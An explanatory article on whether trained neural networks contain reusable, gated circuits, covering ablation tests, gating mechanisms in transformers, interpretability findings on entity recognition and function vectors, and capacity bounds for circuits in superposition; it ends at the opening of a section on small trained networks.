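# Learned gating and reusable circuits in neural networks

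## What does it mean to say a network holds a library of circuits?

According to the library hypothesis, a trained neural network contains many small computations, reuses them across different inputs and tasks, and uses learned signals to select which of them affect the output on a given input. Supporters often add that this is why networks generalise, meaning that they give right answers on inputs that were not in their training data. The idea belongs mostly to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Some parts of the hypothesis have much better evidence than others.

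### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, to reduce the network's error. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one input to another.

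Today's large language models are transformers, and much of the usual vocabulary for their insides comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head's output at position i is

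h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · M x(j)

where x(j) is the vector at position j, M is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies, and A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. The model computes A afresh for every text, while M never changes.

Each head and each MLP block reads the current vector and adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and a last step turns its final value into scores for the possible next tokens. Because the stream is a sum, a head near the bottom of the model can directly influence a block near the top, and two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

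Engineers build transformers out of attention heads and MLP blocks. The library hypothesis is about the divisions that training produces within and across these components, so the existence of the components is not evidence for it.

### Circuits, and the test of cutting them out

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that carries out one identifiable computation. The researcher chooses what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five language models at two scales. The models had between 234 and 1,188 parts when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were individual MLP neurons. A circuit at one scale need not resemble a circuit for the same task at the other.

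"Module" is a stronger word than "circuit". A module does one job, and an engineer could change or remove it with little effect on other jobs. However, *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) found no agreed definition, and lists autonomy, specialisation, reusability, combinability and replaceability as properties that different fields attach to the term. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes a module as specialised for one purpose and consistently reused for it. These are two separate claims, and a network could satisfy one without the other.

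The basic test of a proposed circuit is ablation. The researcher removes the part, by setting its output or its weights to zero or to an average value, runs the network again, and sees which abilities suffer. The difficulty is that removing almost anything does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore compare the damage with that from removing a random set of parts, equal in number and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

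necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after circuit ablation) / accuracy of the intact model

A clearly positive value means that the task depends on these parts more than on an arbitrary handful. To test the converse, sufficiency, researchers keep the circuit, remove everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives. Neither test shows what the circuit computes. For example, a part that every task needs will look necessary for addition even though it isn't specific to addition.

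### Four claims and what would test them

Separability is the claim that the network divides into parts that researchers can study and remove separately. Evidence for it comes from selective damage, which Li and Subramani measure with a specificity gap: the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. If a model lost 40 points on addition when its addition circuit was removed, and an average of 38 when another task's circuit was removed, the gap would be 2 points, and the "addition circuit" would be barely specific to addition. A gap near zero does not quite refute separability, because two tasks may both rely on the same copying step. The network would then have a separable part for copying but none for either task. Stronger evidence against separability would be that every ablation, at every scale and however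 the researcher divides the network, damages unrelated tasks about equally.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) use a finer method in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. They train a network, freeze its weights, and then train a mask on a chosen task. The mask keeps or removes each individual weight, with a penalty that favours removal. The remaining weights form the subnetwork that the task needs. In one experiment, small networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. When only the addition weights remained, a plain feedforward network tended to add even when the input called for multiplication, as one would expect if the two operations used different weights. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, tended to produce invalid outputs instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

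A network reuses a part when that part does the same job in different tasks or contexts. To test for reuse, a researcher can find the part that does a job in one setting, remove it, and check whether the same job fails in another. Duplicate parts for the same job are evidence against reuse. Csordás and colleagues built a task to test this, in which the network receives four numbers and must output a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adder would be enough for both sums, because the operation and the distribution of the numbers are the same. They then inverted the mask for the first pair, which removed every weight that sum needed, and found that the networks had learned addition separately for each pair. The feedforward network's accuracy fell to 20% on the first sum but stayed at 94% on the second, and the LSTM's figures were 2% and 100%.

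These were small networks on a toy problem, and nothing in the task penalised a second copy. Still, the result shows that a network can have separable parts without reusing them, and people do conflate separability with reuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on treating network weights as data, states that modern networks decompose into sub-circuits for reusable functions. It cites Csordás and colleagues in support, although their abstract reports that common networks fail to reuse submodules. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) treats the extent of reuse in language models as a fundamental open question.

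The opposite mistake is to treat overlap as reuse. Reuse requires the same component to do the same job in each task. If the same MLP block appears in the circuits for six tasks, those circuits overlap, but the block contains thousands of neurons, and each task may use different ones.

Selection is the claim that signals computed from the input determine which parts of the network affect the output. A gate is a learned signal that switches another computation on or off, or scales it. The evidence for a gate is convincing when a part's own input is present but a second signal keeps the part from contributing. A neuron that detects curves is inactive on a picture without curves because its input is missing, which is easy to mistake for gating. A researcher who has found a gate should be able to set it by hand, leave the rest of the input unchanged, and see the computation appear in or vanish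 from the output. If setting the supposed gate changes nothing, or changes everything at once, the claim fails for that case. It would fail more broadly if every part ran on every input and the network merely added up the results.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that reuse failed in their experiments because of selection. To share one adder, a network must send both pairs of numbers to it and send each answer back to the right place. Ordinary networks have no built-in tendency to separate this routing from computation, since the same weights have to do both.

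The remaining claim is that having separable, reused and gated parts explains why a network generalises. If a network must compute both a × b and (c + d) × e, a single shared multiplier gets training from both expressions, and so learns to handle a wider range of numbers than either would provide alone. But a network could have such parts and generalise for some other reason. Testing the claim requires comparing networks. If it is right, networks with more sharing should do better on new combinations of familiar elements than equally accurate networks with less, and interfering with the shared parts as they form should reduce accuracy especially on new inputs. Networks that generalise well with no shared parts would be evidence against the claim, as would networks that have clearly separable shared parts but generalise badly.

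### Cars and dog heads in an image classifier

The best-known account of parts built from shared parts is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by working out what individual neurons respond to and then reading the weights between them. An early layer contains a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a curve of about 60 pixels' radius in one orientation. The weights into a curve detector also form a curve. At each point along it, simpler detectors of the matching orientation excite the neuron and those of the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature all take input from the curve detectors. When Olah and colleagues set a curve detector's weights by hand, following their account of how it works, the result behaved much like the original.

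Higher up, the network detects dog heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. For three layers it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. The pathways then merge into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A car detector in a middle layer responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the car signal spreads across neurons that mainly detect other things, many of them dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs rarely appear together. It also makes circuits harder to separate, at least neuron by neuron, because deleting those dog neurons would probably also impair the network's ability to detect cars.

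The network reuses a result here, computing a curve once for many later neurons to use. This is simpler than what the double-addition task demanded, where one operation had to serve two sets of operands, because later neurons can use the result without any routing. (A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 does apply the same weights at every position in the image, but its designers built that in.) The two findings are compatible, since a network may well share features freely while duplicating operations. Feature sharing also has limits. Csordás and colleagues were surprised to find sets of weights in image classifiers that mattered to only one class.

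Olah and colleagues do not describe a mechanism for selecting which circuits to use. A circle detector adds up its inputs through fixed weights, and nothing switches the curve detectors on for one purpose and off for another. The closest thing to a gate is the inhibition between the two dog-head pathways, where strong evidence for one direction suppresses the other. That looks more like competition between two readings of the same picture than a choice of which computation to run. The examples are also a handful of circuits from one network, and Olah and colleagues presented their general claims as deliberately speculative.

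### Where the idea came from

Researchers were building networks out of selectable parts long before anyone looked for such parts in ordinary ones. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from the problem of interference: a single network that must learn several subtasks tends to learn slowly and generalise poorly, because changes that help one subtask spoil another. Their system had several small expert networks and a gating network, which read the input and gave each expert j a probability pⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ), where xⱼ is the gating network's score for that expert. Earlier versions had compared the right answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, and so pushed the experts to patch up one another's errors. Jacobs and colleagues judged each expert on its own answer, in the simplest version with the error

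E = Σᵢ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

where d is the right answer and oᵢ is expert i's output. Experts now competed for cases, and each came to specialise.

In a task that used recordings from 75 speakers, a mixture of four experts learned to tell four vowels apart in an average of 1,124 passes through the training data, while an ordinary network of similar size needed 2,209. The mixture ended up using only two or three of its experts. Both systems scored 90% on new speakers, so in this case dividing the work made training faster but did not improve generalisation. Many current language models use a much-altered version of this design in their mixture-of-experts layers.

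Each of those experts had to produce the whole answer. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced composition, with a system that answered questions about images by combining small trained modules from an inventory. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts attention to the region above the circles, a fourth finds where that region overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether anything is there. On one dataset of photographs, 1,995 modules combined into 66,549 different layouts. Reuse was built into the design, but the system did not learn which modules to select, because a standard grammar parser and a few fixed rules determined which ones ran.

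In 2020, Olah and colleagues began the circuits programme, which instead investigated whether training produces such parts in networks that nobody designed to have them. Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers. In the 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman restated the broader idea that deep learning succeeds because it finds simple programs composed of reusable pieces, but granted that the clean examples so far might be exceptions.

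The library view has two main rivals. One is that a trained network is a large stock of narrow rules, each of which works for a small range of inputs and shares little with the others. The other is that the network is a single tangled computation with no natural parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises a similar concern, proposing that ordinary training tends to leave functions that should be independent interfering with one another.

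## How can fixed weights select which computation to run?

A trained network's weights stay fixed, so it can only select among computations through its activations. The network's ordinary nonlinear functions are enough for this, but it is harder to show that a language model has learned to use them this way.

### Each input uses part of a ReLU layer

Applying ReLU to a neuron's sum is the same as multiplying the sum by 1 or by 0. For a whole layer with weights W and biases b,

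ReLU(Wx + b) = D(x)(Wx + b)

where D(x) is a matrix with ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each neuron whose sum is positive gets a one. If a second matrix V reads the layer's output, the result is V D(x)(Wx + b). A zero in place i of D(x) deletes row i of W and column i of V from the calculation, so for that input the network behaves as if neuron i did not exist. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, and within any one pattern the calculation is linear.

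This holds for every ReLU network, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence for the library hypothesis. Each entry of D(x) also depends only on its own neuron's summed input, so a zero may result from missing input rather than a gate.

### A switch made of two neurons

Let x be a number between 0 and 3, let s be a signal that is either 0 or 1, and let

y = ReLU(2x − 10(1 − s)) + ReLU(3x − 10s)

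When s = 1, the left-hand neuron outputs 2x. The right-hand neuron receives 3x − 10, which is never more than −1, so it outputs zero. When s = 0, the left-hand neuron receives at most −4 and outputs zero, while the right-hand neuron outputs 3x. For x = 2, the network outputs 4 when s = 1 and 6 when s = 0. The weights and x are the same in both cases, so s alone determines whether the network doubles or triples x. In a trained network, s would come from earlier neurons, which might respond to the word "double" or "triple" elsewhere in the text.

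The switch works by subtracting more than the input, so it fails when the input is too large. At x = 4 and s = 1, the right-hand neuron lets through 2, and the output is 10 instead of 8. The switch also needs a fairly exact signal. With x = 2, a signal of 0.9 gives an output of 3 instead of 4, and a signal of 0.5 gives 1, which is neither double nor triple. Such errors matter a great deal when many circuits share the same neurons.

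### Gated units and attention

Many current language models, including the Llama family, replace the plain neurons in their MLP blocks with gated linear units. A common version is SwiGLU:

SwiGLU(x) = V(SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

G, U and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit computes two sums, one from G and one from U, and the first scales the second. Suppose a unit's U sum is 5. If its G sum is 6, the product is about 29.9, and if its G sum is −6, the product is about −0.07, which nearly turns the unit off. A single gated unit can thus do what required a particular arrangement of ReLU neurons. However, the architecture gives every unit a gate that controls only that unit, whether or not the trained network uses it. For the library hypothesis to hold, training would have to coordinate many of these gates so that one signal switches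 a whole circuit.

Attention switches something else, namely which positions in the text a head reads from. The attention weight is

A(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

where the query q(i) and the key k(j) are fixed linear functions of the vectors at positions i and j, and d is their length. A change in the key at position j can cut a head off from that position while the information stored there stays where it is. The weights sum to one, so a head can't shut down altogether, and any weight that one position loses goes to the others. The head also applies the same matrix M to whatever it reads. *Compositional Attention* (2021) argues that this rigid pairing of a search with a single retrieval matrix leads networks to learn redundant parameters, and proposes heads that select a retrieval matrix from a shared pool.

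Several ordinary heads together are more flexible than one. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, reorder the sum over a layer's heads so that the output at position i becomes

Σⱼ ( Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) Mₕ ) x(j)

For each pair of positions, the expression in brackets is a sum of the layer's fixed matrices Mₕ, weighted by the attention weights. With two heads, weights of 0.8 and 0 make the layer apply 0.8 M₁ to the attended position's vector, while weights of 0 and 0.8 make it apply 0.8 M₂. A hypernetwork is a network that sets the weights of another network. In this view of attention, the list of a pair's attention weights across heads is a short code for the operation to perform.

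The reordering is exact algebra, so it also holds for untrained models. To test whether trained models use it, Schug and colleagues gave small transformers examples of a fuzzy-logic function, in which "and" takes the smaller of two numbers and "or" the larger, and had them apply the function to new numbers. Each function combined several terms, and the researchers held some combinations out of training. On the held-out functions, a simple classifier could identify a function's terms from the attention weights across heads. The codes for familiar terms therefore seem to recur in new combinations. But this is a correlation. To establish that the code acts as a gate, researchers would need to set it by hand and see whether the layer computes a different term.

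Schug and colleagues tested the idea by adding a nonlinear step inside the assembled operation and normalising the attention weights across heads. The altered model lost less accuracy than standard ones as the share of held-out combinations grew, so a stronger version of the mechanism helps, at least on this task. Neither kind of model could handle functions made up of terms missing from training.

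### Gates, correlates and operands

To test whether s acts as a gate in the two-neuron switch, we change s while keeping x at 2 and see whether the computation starts or stops.

In a language model, the suspected gate is usually a direction in the residual stream. Researchers often find such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The autoencoder's training penalises the number of features active at once, so their sparsity is partly a product of the method and is not by itself evidence of gating. Researchers can turn a feature up by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream, which is called steering.

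Some features that accompany a behaviour don't help cause it. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that accompany hallucination, here meaning claims that a supplied document does not support. One feature became active before such claims, and setting it to a large positive value steered the model back to what the document supported. Others became active only along with the unsupported words or after them. A feature that becomes active after an error may be useful for detecting errors, but it can't have acted as the gate that allowed them.

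A successful intervention may have changed an operand rather than a gate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model looked up a capital both times, and the intervention changed only the state. A gate instead changes which function the network applies, and should do so across many operands.

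### Known and unknown names

The best-studied candidate is a signal for whether the model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched the sparse autoencoders for features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept those that made this distinction for all four types. The best "unknown" feature responds to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to "20 Angry Men", but not to "LeBron James" or "12 Angry Men".

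Turning up the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Turning up the known-name feature lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-name direction. Effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

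A change in refusals shows that the signal affects the answer, but doesn't show that it controls recall. To check whether it does, Ferrando and colleagues examined the later attention heads that copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more strongly to known names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, even when it was known, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. This comes close to meeting the test, since a signal at the name's position affects how strongly the heads that copy facts from that position attend to it.

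The word "alone" is the weak point, because some of the lost attention could come from rescaling. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's own. Gemma rescales the stream before each component reads it, so if the added vector is at right angles to the rest, everything else shrinks to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its former size. They compared the result with the effect of a random vector of equal length, which is the right control, and blocking the direction in the weights avoids the problem. Their study passes the test for refusal and comes close to passing it for recall. It also found a feature whose activity partly predicted whether the chat model's answer would be wrong, but that finding rests on prediction, so the feature is so far only a correlate.

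Lindsey and colleagues found a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, and checked the results by intervening in the original model. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it has no record of him. This response is driven by a group of "can't answer" features, which are switched on by features active for almost any user's question, so refusal is the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

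This closely fits the definition of a gate. The "can't answer" features receive their usual input in both cases, but for Jordan a second signal suppresses them, much as s suppressed a neuron in the two-neuron switch. When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. When they turned them down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

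They also traced a naturally occurring error to this gate. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, although it did not know the answer. Inhibiting those features strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. The signal seems to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer.

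Other results fit less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and most interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism. Their tracing method also takes the attention pattern as given, so it can't show whether Claude has the attention gate that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. The study passes the test for the refusal pathway in a few prompts.

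In a wider test, the decision looks less like a switch. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information. For each question, they measured a margin, which is the score of the model's highest-scoring token for starting an answer minus that of its highest-scoring token for admitting ignorance. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. To find the components that matter to the margin, they attached an adjustable multiplier to every attention head and MLP block and trained the multipliers. These multipliers are gates that the researchers added, so they don't show whether the model has gates of its own. Between 2.0% and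 11.8% of components mattered, depending on the model.

Components that favour answering tended to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which often failed to outweigh them. Scaling up the abstaining components by a factor of up to three reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased wrongly withheld ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even at a factor of 1,000, the models still attempted many questions that they should have declined. Scaling up the answering components by a factor of ten nearly eliminated wrongly withheld answers. Unexpectedly, removing the answering components mostly turned abstentions into answers, apparently because the models could no longer tell questions they should answer from those they should decline.

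These interventions show that the components affect the decision, but they don't isolate a signal that starts or stops another computation. Most of the evidence points to many components adding to a total, which is the main alternative to selection. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' separate contributions, and it made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin did. The models therefore contained information about answerability that didn't fully control their behavior. The questions in this study differ from those about obscure names, so a gate for familiar names could still exist alongside this more gradual process.

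### Vectors that specify a task

Recognising a name affects whether a model answers, and other studies have looked for signals that determine which task it performs. For example, if a prompt lists "hot: cold" and "tall: short", then "big:", a language model will usually continue with "small". This ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. Then they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they selected the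 10 heads out of 448 that helped most across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model made the model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The test used only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the phrase 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 55.2% of the time with the vector, compared with 1.5% without it.

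No single shift can turn every word into its opposite, so the vector seems to do more than push the output towards certain words. If adding v takes "hot" to "cold", it must also take "cold" to "hot", so adding v twice changes nothing and v must be zero. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector had much less effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that later nonlinear steps have to act on it. Function vectors therefore pass the starting half of the test more convincingly than anything else here, because adding one vector changes the function applied to a query without changing the query, and this works for many queries. This is evidence that the vector acts as a selector, but nobody has yet identified which later components it switches on.

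*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), by Hendel and colleagues, introduced a closely related idea, the task vector. A task vector is the model's internal state at the end of a prompt with examples. A researcher inserts this vector while the model processes a new query without examples. The original prompt doesn't contain the new query, so the vector can't carry its answer. For the method to count as successful, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires accuracy with the inserted vector to be clearly higher than accuracy without examples and close to accuracy with them.

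A task vector might still be something other than a gate. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting one may be like giving the model a condensed example, which it would process with the same mechanism it uses to learn from ordinary examples. The vector would then be more like an input to one general procedure than a switch between separate stored procedures. Task accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities. To establish that task vectors act as gates, a researcher would have to show that different vectors make the model use different downstream components.

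Later work also found limits to function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted them at various points in the prompt for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Effective vectors appeared mainly at the colons where an answer is due, so the models seem to form the signal when they need it instead of maintaining it throughout the prompt. When the prompt had no examples, adding function vectors did not make the Gemma 3 models perform the tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average output on general text. In its comparison for language tasks, only 2 of the 10 heads matched those chosen by the method of Todd and colleagues. A working vector is therefore weak evidence that its heads are the model's only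 source of the signal.

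## How many circuits can one network hold?

A gate can only select computations that the network has room for. If each circuit needed 16 neurons in every layer, a network with layers 4,096 neurons wide could hold 256 circuits that shared no neurons. Mathematical constructions show that a wide enough network can hold many more if circuits share neurons and few run at once. But the gain is much smaller than the usual picture of superposition suggests, and there is little evidence that training achieves it.

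### Storing features

Superposition means storing or computing more things than there are neurons by giving them overlapping sets of neurons. Storage is the easier case. Two neurons can store three features if each feature has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To store a feature, the network adds its direction to the activations. To read the feature back, it takes the dot product of the activations with the same direction. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. If two features are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at a time.

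More neurons leave much more room. Two random directions among 4,096 neurons typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a few active features barely disturb the reading of another. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the number of features that a wide layer can store grows roughly as

exp(D / 2k)

where D is the number of neurons and k the number of features active at once. For D = 4,096 and k = 64, this is e³², or about 80 trillion. The figure is very sensitive to how much interference we allow. If every false reading must stay below half the strength of a true one, 8k replaces 2k and the figure drops to about 3,000. Either way, it is exponential in the width.

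Simple computations on stored features can require no more capacity than recovering those features. In the same analysis, this holds for directly computing whether several given features are all active. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, such bounds apply to what can be recovered from the activations at one place in a network. A circuit with several layers has to compute a result, leave it in a form that the next layer can use, and then repeat the process.

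Computing many outputs in superposition can take far more neurons than representing the same number of features. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features, computing m outputs requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights. For a million outputs, that is about 3,700 neurons before constants. Representing a million features can take on the order of log m neurons, or about 14 before constants. Adler and Shavit also gave a construction for pairwise logic that comes close to their lower bound.

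### Fitting small networks into a large one

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from logical operations to whole circuits. They proposed a way to merge many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network that can perform any few of the tasks at a time. They concluded that the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not just the number of neurons. But they miscalculated how errors build up across layers, and their embedding would let noise grow too much in a deep network. A correction in 2025 used a different embedding and kept the main conclusion.

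The corrected construction places T circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network D neurons wide. At most z circuits are active on any input, and an inactive circuit's neurons should all be at zero. In each layer, the D neurons are split into d groups of D/d. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so two neurons of the same circuit never share a neuron of the large network. Each circuit neuron is copied onto S different neurons in its group, and any two circuits share at most one neuron per group. The network reads a circuit neuron's value by averaging its copies.

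The large weight matrix is a sum of T pieces, one for each circuit. Each piece reads its circuit's averages, applies the circuit's weights, and writes the results to the copies in the next layer. The allocation changes from layer to layer so the same circuits don't keep colliding.

The copies limit the damage from a collision, because an active circuit that hits one of another circuit's S copies shifts the average by only 1/S of its own value. The probability of such a collision in a given group is about S²d/D. If active values have size 1, each active circuit therefore adds a mean squared error of about (S²d/D)(1/S²) = d/D, and z active circuits produce a mean squared overlap error of about zd/D. With D = 4,096, d = 16 and z = 4, the typical size of the overlap error is √(1/64), or 0.125.

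A larger error, the propagation error, appears from the second layer onwards. The overlap error leaves some noise in the readings of inactive circuits, whose weights remain in the large matrix even when the circuits are off. Each inactive circuit processes its noise and writes the result to its own neurons, some of which active circuits are using. About T circuits contribute to this, so in the second layer an active circuit has a typical error of

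√(T · d/D · zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²)

Each further layer adds about the same amount to the squared error.

Even this estimate requires that noise can't pass freely among inactive circuits. If it could, it would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer, or four for 4,096 circuits in the example. So inactive circuits must block small inputs. A negative bias can do this, since ReLU(x − 0.5) outputs zero for any noise below 0.5. Neurons that only inactive circuits use then stay at zero, and noise passes only through the few neurons that active circuits have switched on.

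For the error to stay below the signal in every circuit and on every input, T can be at most of the order of

D² / (z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. The D²/d² comes from a budget of weights. Each circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so in the example 65,536 circuits would use up the whole budget. Dividing by z² = 16 leaves 4,096 circuits, sixteen times as many as dedicated neurons would allow.

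That figure omits constants and logarithmic factors, both of which matter. With 4,096 circuits, the propagation error is 0.5 in the second layer and as large as the signal by the fifth. Requiring T log T, rather than T, to stay below 4,096 reduces the number of circuits to about 630. The number of copies is also limited. At most (D/d)(D/d − 1) / (S(S − 1)) circuits can have S copies each without some pair of circuits sharing two, so 4,096 circuits can have no more than four copies per neuron. In the worst case, the four active circuits would corrupt all four copies of an inactive circuit's neuron.

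The bound is more informative about how the number of circuits grows with width. If the width quadruples to 16,384, the bound rises sixteenfold, to about 65,000 circuits, while giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 1,024. So a wide network could hold a very large number of circuits as long as few run at once. The number of features it can store still grows far faster. Even on the stricter estimate, the same change in width raises that number from 3,000 to 80 trillion.

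### Testing the constructions by hand

The researchers behind the correction tested it by setting a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, where dedicated neurons would allow 250. Each circuit rotated its own two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, but only if an on-signal α was 1. A plain rotation would not have worked, because it turns a small error into another small error and never removes it. Two of each circuit's four neurons recomputed the on-signal at every layer:

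α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This sends any value below 0.25 to 0 and any value above 0.75 to 1. The on-signal is a gate, but the researchers built it in.

With one circuit active, the average error stayed below that of a trivial guess for four of the five rotations, and all 557 circuits beat that guess for the first two. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Errors grew faster than the theory predicted, apparently because noise pushed the on-signals of inactive circuits past 0.25. This switched on more neurons, which let in more noise.

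The theory worked well while T(d/D)² stayed below about 0.004. In this network that means 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if each circuit had its own neurons. If the same threshold applied to the earlier example, the limit would be about 262 circuits instead of 4,096, although the threshold probably depends on the kind of circuit. Extra layers just for cleaning up noise might help, but they work only on values from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, whereas a rotating vector can point in any direction.

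Gibson (2025) avoided noise entirely in *Ping pong computation in superposition* by allowing exactly one active circuit. The layer is divided into blocks of neurons, and each circuit corresponds to a pair of blocks. The input includes a code that specifies the pair. At each step, the code applies a huge negative bias to every block except the one that should receive the result, so all the others output zero. The computation alternates between the two blocks, with freely chosen weights for each step. Ten blocks form 45 pairs, so there can be more circuits than blocks.

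Gibson tested a similar design on one-layer circuits. The construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits. A count of circuits also means little unless the network itself has to store them, and this design may not require that. Gibson later pointed out that if the input can carry an arbitrary code, the code could contain the circuit's weights, and the network would only need a general-purpose emulator. A commenter agreed that this was a good argument against the setup.

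### What small trained networks do

These constructions show what weights can express, but Bushnaq and Mendel cautioned that the structures real networks learn depend on training, and that real data may not have the kind of sparsity that favours such circuits. Researchers have therefore trained small networks with too few neurons for their task to see whether the networks learn to share neurons between circuits.

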